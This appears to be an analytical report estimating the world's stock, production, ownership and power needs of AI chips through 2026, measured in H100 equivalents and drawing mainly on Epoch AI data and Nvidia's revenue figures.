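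In May 2026 Epoch AI expected the world's stock to grow about threefold during the year, as it had in 2025. That would bring it to 60 million H100e by the end of December, compared with 49 million on the 2.5-fold growth path. The forecast was rough. It was based on the large cloud companies' capital spending growing about 70% a year, and Epoch AI also allowed for growth of only two- to threefold in the same passage.

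The other comes from *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* (Liang, 2026), which summarises Epoch AI's data for July 2026. It gives more than 60 large data centres a combined capacity of about 12 million H100e, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power. Those figures imply a world total of about 44 million H100e, well above any path in the table for that date. The most likely explanation is that the 12 million includes planned capacity and the 27% does not, since some of the 60 sites are still under construction. Alternatively, the extrapolation may be too low.

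The totals in chips and gigawatts also depend on which chips buyers received in 2026. Broadcom's TPUs averaged 2.5 H100e each in the third quarter, about the same as a Blackwell in a rack, while Trainium2 and Ascend chips are below 1. If the new chips averaged 2 to 2.4 H100e each, there would be 11 to 13 million of them since the end of 2025, for a total of 32 to 34 million chips.

A B300 draws about 550 watts per H100e and a TPUv7 about 410, while the Trainium2 and Huawei's chips draw more than either. At an average of 530 watts per H100e, the new chips add about 14 gigawatts. That would bring the total for the world's AI chips to about 27 gigawatts at full load, and the data centres to house them all would need a little over 50 gigawatts.

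### How many of them are running

Nvidia often sells chips to companies that assemble servers, so part of the deployment lag occurs before the final buyer receives them. Installation alone then takes weeks or months, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, disclosed in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months to install before it began earning money. By late 2025 the company said installation took weeks. The improvement shortens only the final stage, and other buyers may well be slower because CoreWeave's business depends on getting chips running quickly.

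Epoch AI estimates the number of working chips by counting those sold by an earlier date, to allow for the delay between sale and use. If the delay is one quarter, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, equal to the total sold by the end of September. If it is two quarters, only about 12 million were running. In its later work on chip users, Epoch AI assumes a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters, with one quarter as the middle value.

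On the 2.5-fold path, the same method gives the following for the end of November 2026, when the total sold was 46 million H100e.

| Deployment lag | H100e running | Share of all H100e sold |
|---|---|---|
| Half a quarter | 41 million | 89% |
| One quarter | 37 million | 80% |
| Two quarters | 29 million | 63% |

Even if the delay between selling a chip and putting it to use stays the same, the number of chips waiting to be used grows as sales grow. With a delay of one quarter, about 4 million H100e were not yet in use at the end of 2025, and about 9 million eleven months later. Most of these chips were sold recently, so the increase doesn't imply hoarding, although a shortage of electricity could keep some idle for longer.

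The lag also varies by designer. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips were apparently already in use when the company announced the number, so subtracting a quarter's worth would undercount them. They made up less than 5% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, so this barely changes the totals above.

### Unsold chips

Epoch AI's totals cover chips sold and leave out the unsold inventory of Nvidia and other sellers, so somewhat more chips exist than the totals show.

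Such stocks can build up when export rules change. A year after the ban on H20 sales to China, Nvidia was preparing to export the more powerful H200 there, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). An H200 counts as one H100e, so every 200,000 in a warehouse at the end of 2025 would have added 1% to the world total. Even a very large inventory would change that total by less than the uncertainty in the sales estimates. It would matter more to a buyer looking for chips that month, because inventory is available immediately.

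### How long chips last

Nobody publishes how many AI chips owners retire. Epoch AI gives a range of three to six years for a chip's lifespan and says the exact figure is controversial.

There is better evidence on how long chips stay in use for the most demanding work. For leading designs since Nvidia's V100, the predecessor of the A100, Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. The median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. Chips can stay useful for longer, because one that is too slow for training the largest models can still serve users or train smaller ones. The measurement also starts when the design first goes on sale, and many buyers receive their chips a year or two later.

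Chip lifespan hardly affects the world total at present. If every chip stopped working exactly three years after its sale, the short end of the range, everything sold before December 2023 would be gone by the end of November 2026. According to the quarterly data, those sales were about 1.4 million H100e, or 3% of the 46 million. With a four-year life, the loss would be about 0.5%.

A three-year life would have a larger effect on a simple count of chips, removing about 2.9 million, or 9% of the total. Retiring them would also free about 1.3 gigawatts of chip power, which an owner short of electricity could use for newer chips.

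A three-year limit on chip life is probably too short for 2026. GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of the year because computing power was scarce, which gave owners a reason to keep old chips running. Retirements would become important if sales stopped growing. With level sales and a five-year life, owners would retire a fifth of all chips each year, and the stock would stop growing once yearly retirements equalled yearly sales.

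### Who owns the chips

Five American companies own most of the world's AI chips: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The industry calls them hyperscalers because they run the largest networks of data centres. Epoch AI estimates that they owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Google was the largest owner, with about 5 million H100e, or a quarter of the total. Nearly 4 million of that was in its own TPUs (90% interval 3.1 to 4.5 million). Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together owned roughly 35% of the world total. Nvidia supplied most of the computing power bought by each hyperscaler except Google.

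Owners outside the five include CoreWeave and other specialised clouds, Chinese companies, and Elon Musk's xAI, which SpaceX has since acquired. The attribution of chips to owners is informal in places. An outside investor may co-own a data centre with the technology company that runs it, as with some of xAI's sites, and lenders may hold the chips as collateral.

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power, or about 1 million H100e, which is less than any one of the largest hyperscalers owned. That figure leaves out chips smuggled past US export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Including these chips would raise China's share to about 8%. The world total already includes them, because Nvidia recorded their original sale to a buyer elsewhere.

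Epoch AI reached a similar estimate using customs records. It found that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States. These shares are by location, which isn't quite the same as ownership, since a Chinese company can rent chips in another country.

### Who uses them

Most leading AI developers rent their computing power, so the largest users are not the largest owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives the newest systematic estimates of use, which are for the end of 2025 and cover research, training and serving users. The last column below compares them with the 16 million H100e running at that time, assuming a one-quarter lag.

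| Developer | H100e in use, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

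Together the five used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of what was running. With a two-quarter lag the share would be about half.

OpenAI's figure is the best supported, because the company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. Epoch AI converts that capacity into a number of chips using the mix of chip models that Nvidia was selling. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025, is almost the same, at 1.64 million H100e. The main doubt is whether the 1.9 gigawatts covers only IT equipment, as Epoch AI thinks, or the whole site. If it covers the whole site, OpenAI had just over 1 million H100e.

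The estimate also leaves out the chips that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them could raise the estimate by up to a quarter.

Anthropic's figure relies on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. OpenAI had an interest in making its rival's number look small. But the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic alone had nearly 500,000 H100e, and another in Mississippi had perhaps 200,000. Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere, so a total of more than 1 million is reasonable.

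Google's and Meta's total chip stocks are known, but it is hard to work out how much of each goes to different uses. Google says about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, and some of the rest runs search, advertising and recommendations. Meta also uses large AI models to rank posts and adverts. Outside analysts thought in mid-2025 that these models used about as much of Meta's computing power as its frontier AI work did.

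More than half of the world's AI chips in operation were therefore probably not being used to build or serve these five developers' models. Besides recommendations, the chips' likely uses include smaller companies' language models, openly released models, and models for images, video, biology and robotics.

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of running chips has probably risen during 2026, because the two companies have been expanding faster than the industry as a whole. Some outside forecasts gave each of them 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, which Epoch AI takes to imply roughly a fourfold increase in computing power. Together they would then have almost 12 million H100e. On the 2.5-fold path, with a one-quarter lag, that would be about 30% of all running chips, up from 18% a year earlier. Part of the increase comes from other developers' chips. For example, Anthropic has rented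 all of xAI's first Memphis data centre, which has about 300,000 H100e.

A fourfold increase during 2026 would give Anthropic about 4.8 million H100e by the end of December, but its spending suggests that it was still well below that in the third quarter. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure that quarter, according to Epoch AI, or close to $40 billion a year. At $1.50 to $2.50 per H100e per hour, the range Epoch AI used for Anthropic's costs in 2024, that would pay for 1.8 to 3 million H100e.

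## How many AI chips are made each year?

Chip designers sold about 9.5 million AI chips in 2025, with the computing power of about 13.5 million H100s. In 2026 they are on course to sell around 13 million chips, with the computing power of about 29 million H100s. Nobody publishes factory output, so these figures count sales and deliveries, which trail it by a few weeks or months.

Each cell below gives millions of chips, then millions of H100e.

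| Designer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.6 / 1.2 | 3.9 / 3.3 | 4.4 / 8.8 | 6.5–6.9 / 17–20 |
| Google | 0.7 / 0.1 | 2.1 / 1.0 | 2.7 / 2.8 | 2.6–3.0 / 6–7 |
| Amazon | – | 0.9 / 0.3 | 1.1 / 0.7 | 1–2 / 0.9–1.5 |
| AMD | – | 0.4 / 0.5 | 0.4 / 0.7 | 0.4–0.7 / 0.9–1.7 |
| Huawei | – | 0.45 / 0.18 | 0.8 / 0.53 | 0.6–1.2 / 0.5–0.9 |
| Cambricon | – | 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.11 / 0.03 | up to 0.3 / up to 0.1 |
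| Total | 2.3 / 1.3 | 7.8 / 5.3 | 9.5 / 13.5 | about 13 / about 29 |

The Nvidia figures are revenue divided by price, with each fiscal quarter's sales split between calendar years by the number of days that fall in each. For 2023, a fifth of compute revenue is assumed to have come from A100s and the rest from Hoppers. Amazon's 2024 figure is the middle of a wide range because its output of older chips that year is very uncertain.

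Google's yearly figures are the roughest. Its TPUs totalled nearly 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, but dividing that total by year depends on how much Google spent and when each model entered production.

The H100e columns for 2023 to 2025, plus about 300,000 H100e that Nvidia sold in 2022, total 20.4 million, which agrees with the estimated stock at the end of 2025. For 2025 alone, Epoch AI says only that the designers it covers sold "over 10M" H100e.

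### The last quarter of 2025

The fourth quarter of 2025 is the most recent with a figure for every large designer. The data-visualisation site Voronoi lists 2.96 million H100e for Nvidia, 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei. Nvidia supplied about two-thirds of the 4.5 million total.

Most of these numbers can be checked against other evidence, such as Nvidia's revenue. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* reports that Nvidia's compute revenue was $43.0 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 October 2025. About $12 billion of that came in October. At $41,000 per Blackwell, that is about 300,000 chips, or 0.75 million H100e. Adding the 2.2 million H100e estimated for the rest of the year gives 2.95 million, almost exactly Voronoi's number.

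Amazon's 221,000 H100e is equivalent to about 330,000 Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon received about 650,000 of these chips in the second half of 2025, or about 325,000 a quarter.

The Huawei number is much weaker evidence because it is a quarter of Epoch AI's full-year estimate of 530,000 H100e, not an estimate of what Huawei shipped in those months.

Google's number is about 30% higher than it would be at the previous quarter's pace. The increase is plausible because Google was switching to the far more powerful TPUv7 at the time. But Epoch AI had expected most of the TPUv7 increase to come in 2026, so the timing is uncertain.

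### Why computing power grows faster than the number of chips

Between 2024 and 2025 the number of chips sold rose by only about 22%, while the computing power sold rose about 2.5-fold. The two are related by a simple product:

$$\text{growth in H100e} = \text{growth in chips} \times \text{growth in H100e per chip}$$

$$2.5 \approx 1.22 \times 2.1$$

So most of the increase came from better chips. The average computing power of a chip sold rose from about 0.7 H100e in 2024 to about 1.4 in 2025.

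Nvidia went from selling mostly Hoppers in 2024 to mostly Blackwells in 2025. In 2024 it also sold about a million H20s, the slower version for China. In 2025 it sold about 3.2 million Blackwells, which in rack systems each have the computing power of about 2.5 H100s. Hopper sales fell to roughly 700,000 and H20 sales to about half a million.

| Nvidia | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | 3.9 million | 4.4 million | 1.1-fold |
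| Computing dies | 4.1 million | 7.7 million | 1.9-fold |
| H100e | 3.3 million | 8.8 million | 2.7-fold |

The row for dies matters because a Blackwell package has two of them, so package counts alone understate the growth in production. Nvidia's suppliers had to make nearly twice as much computing silicon in 2025, even though the number of finished packages barely rose. Only the remaining 1.4-fold improvement came from more powerful dies.

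The H20 also distorts the count. Without it, Nvidia's packages rose from 2.9 million to 3.9 million, an increase of more than a third.

Nvidia's revenue and chip prices also imply that the computing power it sold grew about 2.7 times in a year. Its compute revenue grew 59% between fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026, from $102.3 billion to $162.3 billion. Buyers paid about $28,200 per H100e for Hopper chips in 2024 and about $16,000 per H100e for Blackwell chips a year later, so each dollar bought about 1.7 times as much computing power. Multiplying 1.59 by 1.7 gives 2.7.

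Computing power also grew faster than chip counts at other designers. AMD sold about as many chips in 2025 as in 2024, perhaps slightly fewer, but its newer MI350 series raised the total computing power of its chips by around 40%. Huawei's chip count rose by nearly 80%, and its total computing power almost tripled because it moved from the Ascend 910B to the more powerful 910C.

### The growth trend

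According to Epoch AI, output has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. Growth since 2024 has been slower, at 2.5-fold a year, which doubles output every nine months.

The yearly totals above show the same slowdown. Output rose about fourfold from 2023 to 2024, which slightly overstates the growth because the 2023 total covers only Nvidia and Google. It then rose about 2.5-fold from 2024 to 2025, or 2.7-fold if 200,000 H100e of Google's TPUs counted in 2024 belong in 2025. The estimate for 2026 implies growth of about 2.1-fold.

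Growth in computing power is bound to be uneven, because computing power per chip jumps when a large designer changes generations and then stays nearly flat until the next change. Nvidia made such a jump in 2025 with Blackwell. Its next generation, Rubin, started so late in 2026 that most of the effect will come in 2027. Slower growth in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the long-run trend has changed, especially since the number of chips is growing faster than it did in 2025.

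### Nvidia in 2026

Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. Converting this to a number of GPUs requires first subtracting networking revenue. Nvidia last published that figure separately for the quarter to April 2026, when it had tripled in a year to $14.8 billion.

Since networking has been growing faster, compute's share had probably slipped a little by October. If it was 78%, compute revenue was about $84 billion. At $43,000, the central price for a GB300:

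$$\frac{\$84\ \text{billion}}{\$43{,}000} \approx 1.95\ \text{million GPUs}$$

That is about 150,000 GPUs a week, enough to fill about 2,100 of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia said in spring 2025 that the hyperscalers were installing almost 1,000 of these racks a week.

The next table applies the same price to earlier quarters. The revenue figures come from quarterly data that Nvidia published in August 2026 and from its later results. Compute revenue for the last two quarters is an estimate.

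| Quarter ending | Data-centre revenue | Compute revenue | GPUs at $43,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $51.2 billion | $43.0 billion | 1.0 million |
| January 2026 | $62.3 billion | $51.3 billion | 1.2 million |
| April 2026 | $75.2 billion | $60.4 billion | 1.4 million |
| July 2026 | $89.0 billion | about $72 billion | 1.7 million |
| October 2026 | $107.6 billion | about $84 billion | 1.95 million |

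The number of GPUs nearly doubled over the year. It grew more slowly than the headline 110% rise in revenue because networking revenue grew faster, from $8.2 billion to perhaps $24 billion.

Price is still the largest source of error. Epoch AI's price range for the GB300, combined with a compute share of 75 to 82%, gives 1.7 to 2.3 million GPUs for the October quarter. The lower half of that range seems more likely, for two reasons. Some compute revenue comes from other products, such as CPUs sold on their own. Nvidia's gross margin also stayed near 75% as memory got more expensive, which suggests that the company passed some of the extra cost on to buyers.

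Nvidia's own statements about volume don't narrow this much. In May 2026, chief financial officer Colette Kress said that model developers and hyperscalers had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of Blackwells, according to CIO Dive. Sales in the quarter could still have been 1.4 million, since Nvidia has other customers and delivered chips take time to install, but they could also have been far lower.

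#### What Rubin changes

The October quarter included the first revenue from Rubin. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) called this a record debut. But *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) pointed out that Nvidia gave neither a shipment count nor an average price. The table above treats every Rubin as a GB300, which probably makes the number of chips slightly too high and the computing power too low.

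For example, a Rubin might cost about $64,000, 50% more than a GB300, and have three times its computing power. If 80% of the $20 billion was compute revenue, Nvidia would have sold about 250,000 Rubins, totaling 1.9 million H100e. The same money would have bought about 370,000 GB300s, totaling 0.9 million H100e. On these assumptions, Nvidia's total for the quarter would be 5.9 million H100e instead of 4.9 million.

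#### The whole of 2026

A total for calendar year 2026 also has to include Nvidia's sales in January, November and December. January's share of compute revenue was about $14 billion, and the three quarters from February to October brought in about $217 billion.

Nvidia expects $130 billion of revenue in the current quarter. This quarter has an extra week, according to Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), an account of the company's November call with analysts, so the forecast is only about 4% higher per week than the previous quarter's revenue. Excluding networking and the part of the quarter that falls in January 2027, the forecast adds about $63 billion to Nvidia's 2026 compute revenue.

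The year's total is then about $294 billion. At $43,000 each, that is 6.8 million GPUs, or 17 million H100e. If Rubin is as powerful as in the example and its revenue doubles in the current quarter, the total would be closer to 20 million H100e, with slightly fewer chips.

Nvidia's forecast may well be too low. In August it forecast revenue of $108 billion for the October quarter, and the actual figure was $115.8 billion. Beating this forecast by 7% too would add only about 100,000 GPUs to the calendar year's total. Nvidia expects revenue to grow about 75% in the fiscal year to January 2028, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026).

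### Google, Amazon and AMD in 2026

Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 485,000 TPUs (1 million H100e) in the second quarter of 2026 and 800,000 (2 million H100e) in the third. If first-quarter shipments matched the second quarter's, and fourth-quarter shipments are between 1 and 1.5 times the third quarter's, the total for the year would be 6 to 7 million H100e, more than twice the 2025 total.

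The number of TPUs would be 2.6 to 3.0 million, about the same as in 2025. The average TPU sold in 2025 had roughly one H100e of computing power, compared with 2.5 in the third quarter of 2026. Like Nvidia's Blackwell, the TPUv7 has two computing dies, so Broadcom still needed considerably more silicon.

From 2026, some of these TPUs also go to outside buyers, including Anthropic. This doesn't affect a count based on Broadcom's shipments, but it would make an estimate based on Google's own spending too low.

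Amazon's production is much harder to estimate. Amazon last gave a volume figure in February 2026, when it reported 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. It said that month that the newer Trainium3, generally available since December 2025, was already "delivering production workloads", but gave no number. The only public estimate that Epoch AI found useful was from February 2025, when Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would make about 180,000 Trainium3 chips that year.

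If Amazon's quarterly deliveries stayed at the 221,000 H100e of the last quarter of 2025, they would total 0.9 million H100e in 2026. If they grew by 22% a quarter, the top of the 11 to 22% range that Epoch AI inferred for 2025, the total would be 1.5 million. A fast switch to Trainium3 could take it higher still.

AMD's 2026 volume is also a guess. At its late-2025 pace, AMD would sell 0.9 million H100e. If it grew as fast as the industry has since 2024, it would sell about 1.7 million. OpenAI and Meta have committed to 12 gigawatts of AMD chips, but over several years, so the commitments don't show how much AMD delivered in 2026.

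The uncertainty about Amazon and AMD has little effect on the world total. Even if both were at the top of their ranges, they would supply only about a tenth of the computing power sold in 2026.

### Chinese output

IDC counted 1.65 million AI cards from Chinese vendors in 2025, roughly a sixth of the AI chips sold worldwide. Together, those cards had only about 0.75 million H100 equivalents (H100e) of computing power, or 5 to 6% of the total sold.

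The table lists the main chip models, with Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 and 2025. The 2026 figures are company plans and targets reported in the press.

| Chips sold | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910B | about 400,000 | about 200,000 | no estimate |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 50,000 | about 600,000 | 600,000–1.2 million |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 and 690 | about 25,000 | about 110,000 | up to 300,000 |

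Most estimates of Huawei's 2024 output of Ascend 910B chips are close. The news site 36Kr reported about 400,000, and SemiAnalysis and Bernstein both estimated 450,000, but the Financial Times reported 200,000. The only estimate for the 910C, from SemiAnalysis, is about 50,000.

Huawei's 910C output in 2026 is difficult to forecast because estimates for 2025 range from 300,000 to more than 650,000. Bloomberg reported that Huawei made about 300,000 in 2025 and planned to double that in 2026, which would be about 600,000. Epoch AI thinks Huawei had already made that many in 2025. If Epoch AI is right, a 2026 target of 600,000 would mean no growth, while doubling output would mean making 1.2 million.

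Huawei may also miss its plan. It used to import high-bandwidth memory and TSMC-made computing dies, but tighter export controls have since restricted both.

Cambricon's past output is better documented. Its annual report lists 127,673 units produced in 2025, up 410% from the year before, which implies about 25,000 in 2024. That estimate is supported by independent reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was buying about 20,000 Siyuan 590s. Those purchases would be 80% of 25,000, and Cambricon's largest customer, widely thought to be ByteDance, provided 79% of its 2024 revenue.

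Cambricon grew so fast in 2025 partly because the US government blocked exports of the H20, which left Chinese companies short of alternatives. Four new buyers joined its top five customers that year.

Bloomberg reported that Cambricon was aiming to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, including up to 300,000 Siyuan 590s and 690s. That would nearly triple its output of leading chips. The 690 was not due to enter mass production until the second half of the year, so most of the 300,000 would have to be 590s. At 0.26 H100e each, 300,000 Siyuan 590s would equal about 80,000 H100e, roughly what Nvidia sells in a day and a half.

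DIGITIMES forecasts shipments of 2.1 million high-end Chinese accelerators in 2026, up from about 900,000 in 2025. The 2026 figure is higher than these plans add up to, but it also covers other vendors. If the chips averaged 0.5 to 0.7 H100e each, they would total 1.1 to 1.5 million H100e, and China's share of world output would still be around 4 or 5%.

Chinese companies may buy more of these chips than they otherwise would, because Nvidia is selling them so little. Nvidia assumed no data-centre compute revenue from China in its outlook for the October quarter.

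### The world total for 2026

The ranges for each chip designer add up to 26 to 31 million H100e for 2026. Growth of 2.5-fold a year from 4 million in the last quarter of 2025 would give about 29 million. The two estimates aren't fully independent, since both rely on Epoch AI's prices, but the first also uses 2026 revenue and shipment figures that the second doesn't use.

The 4 million starting point is the difference between two rounded stock figures, 16 million and 20 million. Voronoi's figures add up to 4.5 million, which would give 33 million for the year at the same growth rate. That is about 2 million H100e more than the total if every designer reached the top of its range, so 29 million seems the better central estimate. Production could be anywhere from 25 to 36 million, given the uncertainty about growth and about Rubin.

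The number of chips made each year is uncertain because it depends heavily on the cheaper models. The ranges for each designer add up to between 11 and 14 million, and counting every smaller Chinese vendor could add another million. These extra chips would hardly change total computing power.

### Output in gigawatts per year

Electric power gives a third measure of output. To convert, multiply the computing power sold by the average power each H100e needs, then double the result for the rest of the data centre. For 2026, with an average of 530 watts per H100e:

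$$29\ \text{million} \times 530\ \text{W} \times 2 \approx 31\ \text{GW}$$

| Year | H100e sold | Watts per H100e | Power of the chips alone | Data-centre power needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5.3 million | about 740 | 4 GW | 8 GW |
| 2025 | 13.5 million | about 560 | 7.5 GW | 15 GW |
| 2026 | 29 million | about 530 | 15 GW | 31 GW |

The AI chips sold in 2026 therefore need more data-centre capacity than all those sold up to the end of 2025, which need about 26 gigawatts. Nvidia's GPUs account for roughly 9 or 10 of the 15 gigawatts of chip power.

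Total power draw has grown faster than the number of chips because newer chips each use more power. The average was about 800 watts for chips sold in 2025 and nearly 1,200 watts for those sold in 2026.

If 2026 output is 25 to 36 million H100e instead of 29 million, the chips would need 26 to 38 gigawatts. 38 gigawatts is less likely than 36 million H100e, because output that high would probably mean that Rubins are more powerful than assumed, and they would then also need fewer watts per H100e.

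Output rose during the year, so the current annual rate is higher than the year's total. On the 2.5-fold path, designers are selling about 10 million H100e in the last quarter of 2026. A full year at that rate would be 40 million H100e, enough to fill about 42 gigawatts of data centres.

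## How many chips does one gigawatt run?

One gigawatt of data-centre capacity runs about 400,000 AI chips of the kind companies are buying in 2026. The number falls with each generation because newer chips draw more power. A gigawatt could run about 830,000 of Nvidia's A100s, the leading chip of 2022, but only about 210,000 of its new Rubins. Together, those Rubins would have roughly seven times as much computing power as the A100s.

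### The formula

The conversion is a single division:

$$\text{chips per gigawatt} = \frac{1{,}000{,}000\ \text{kW}}{\text{facility power per chip}}$$

$$\text{facility power per chip} = (\text{chip TDP} + \text{its share of server and network power}) \times \text{overhead for cooling and losses}$$

The part in brackets is the IT power per chip. The easiest way to get it is to divide a server's maximum power, which manufacturers publish, by the number of chips inside. That covers the chips and everything that shares their server, but leaves out the switches and management computers elsewhere in the building.

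Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* specifies 1.2 megawatts for a block of eight GB200 racks with their network and storage equipment. The racks alone draw 1.056 megawatts, so the other equipment adds about 14%. Epoch AI applies the same 14% to every type of chip, although its model of OpenAI's computing power uses a range of zero to 35%.

The last factor is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of facility power to IT power, which accounts for cooling and electrical losses. PUE is normally an annual average, and Google's data centres averaged 1.09 in 2025. A site's capacity also has to cover the hottest days, so the peak ratio is higher. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else. The 96 large sites in its data-centre database have 15.1 gigawatts of IT capacity and 19.6 gigawatts of facility capacity, a ratio of 1.3, which the calculations below use. Using 1.2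 would raise the number of chips per gigawatt by 8%, and using 1.4 would lower it by 7%.

### Nvidia's chips

Nvidia's standard H100 server holds eight GPUs and draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per GPU. The H100 itself accounts for up to 700 watts of that. With the two overheads:

$$\frac{10.2\ \text{kW}}{8} \times 1.14 \times 1.3 \approx 1.89\ \text{kW} \qquad\qquad \frac{1{,}000{,}000\ \text{kW}}{1.89\ \text{kW}} \approx 530{,}000\ \text{chips}$$

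The later chips come in racks of 72. According to the server maker HPE, a GB200 rack draws 132 kilowatts, which is 1,833 watts per GPU. A GB300 rack draws between 132 and 140 kilowatts, and Epoch AI uses the top of that range. A Vera Rubin rack draws 227 kilowatts at its highest power setting, or about 3,150 watts per GPU, according to Nvidia's power-management guide.

One Rubin counts as 8.8 H100e, based on the 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second in Nvidia's specifications. That ratio is a little higher than the 7.6 used in the earlier example of Nvidia's Rubin sales.

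### Google's and Amazon's chips

The power figures for custom chips are less certain. Amazon has not published the Trainium2's power use, so Epoch AI uses data from the data centres that house the chips to estimate it at about 871 watts of IT power per chip.

Epoch AI's estimate of 410 watts per H100e implies a TDP of about 955 watts for Google's TPUv7. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.74 to cover the server and network, using a factor from Nvidia's GB200 rack. That gives about 1,660 watts of IT power. The factor could easily be wrong for the TPUv7, since Google designs its own servers and networks.

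In *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services*, Anthropic said it expected its deal for up to a million TPUs to bring "well over a gigawatt" online in 2026. On the estimate above, a million TPUv7s would need 1.7 gigawatts of IT power, or about 2.2 gigawatts for the whole site. Both figures are consistent with the announcement, but its wording is too vague to confirm either.

### Chips and computing power per gigawatt

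The table shows the results for both meanings of "gigawatt". H100e figures are in millions.

| Chip | IT power per chip | Chips per GW of facility power | H100e per GW of facility power | Chips per GW of IT power | H100e per GW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.93 kW | 830,000 | 0.26 | 1,080,000 | 0.34 |
| H100 | 1.45 kW | 530,000 | 0.53 | 690,000 | 0.69 |
| Trainium2 | 0.87 kW | 880,000 | 0.58 | 1,150,000 | 0.75 |
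| TPUv7 | 1.66 kW | 460,000 | 1.08 | 600,000 | 1.40 |
| GB200 | 2.09 kW | 370,000 | 0.93 | 480,000 | 1.21 |
| GB300 | 2.22 kW | 350,000 | 0.88 | 450,000 | 1.14 |
| Rubin | 3.59 kW | 210,000 | 1.89 | 280,000 | 2.46 |

From the A100 to Rubin, the power per chip rose about fourfold and the computing power per chip about 28-fold. A gigawatt therefore runs about a quarter as many Rubins as A100s, but the Rubins have about seven times the total computing power.

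Computing power per gigawatt doesn't improve with every new chip. A GB300 draws more power than a GB200 but has the same 8-bit speed, so a gigawatt of GB300s has slightly less computing power by this measure. In return for the extra power, buyers get more memory, which H100e doesn't count.

A chip's power rating can also change within a generation. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reports that Nvidia raised the Rubin GPU's rating from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts before launch. If the rest of the rack stayed the same, that change cut the number of Rubins per gigawatt by about a sixth.

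### Why Nvidia fits 400,000 Rubins into a gigawatt

Nvidia advertises 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt data centre, or 400,000 per gigawatt, which is almost twice the figure in the table. Running them all at full power at once would take 126 megawatts for the racks, before counting cooling, so the site could not do it.

The advertised number relies on MaxLPS, a scheme that Nvidia says fits up to 40% more GPUs into the same site. Operators normally reserve enough power for every rack to run at its maximum, but the racks rarely all peak at once. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centres use 60 to 80% of their power capacity on average. Nvidia's software moves the unused allowance between racks. The site also saves power by cooling with water at 45°C, which needs less refrigeration.

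Reaching the full 40% depends on the climate, a building designed for warm-water cooling, and the chips' workload. Nvidia says training leaves less spare power than inference. A gigawatt filled this way would run chips rated at 3.5 million H100e in total, but they could not all run at peak speed at the same time.

*DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, from the server maker Supermicro, describes a more conventional design, with 1,152 Rubins in every 5 megawatts, or 230,000 per gigawatt. The formula gives nearly the same number, 232,000, with a hyperscaler's overhead of 1.2.

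### Is a site's power twice that of its chips?

This report's earlier gigawatt estimates came from doubling the chips' TDP, which is Epoch AI's rule of thumb. The server figures show how accurate that rule is for each of Nvidia's recent chips.

| Chip | TDP | Facility power per chip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.7 kW | 1.89 kW | 2.7 |
| GB200 | 1.2 kW | 2.72 kW | 2.3 |
| GB300 | 1.4 kW | 2.88 kW | 2.1 |
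| Rubin | 2.3 kW | 4.67 kW | 2.0 |

The rule works well for the newest chips but gives too low a figure for older ones. Parts other than the GPUs use 45% of the power in an H100 server, compared with 27% in a Rubin rack. Epoch AI's own breakdown of a GB200 data centre gives a total of 2.44 times the GPUs' power, because it uses a cooling overhead of 1.4.

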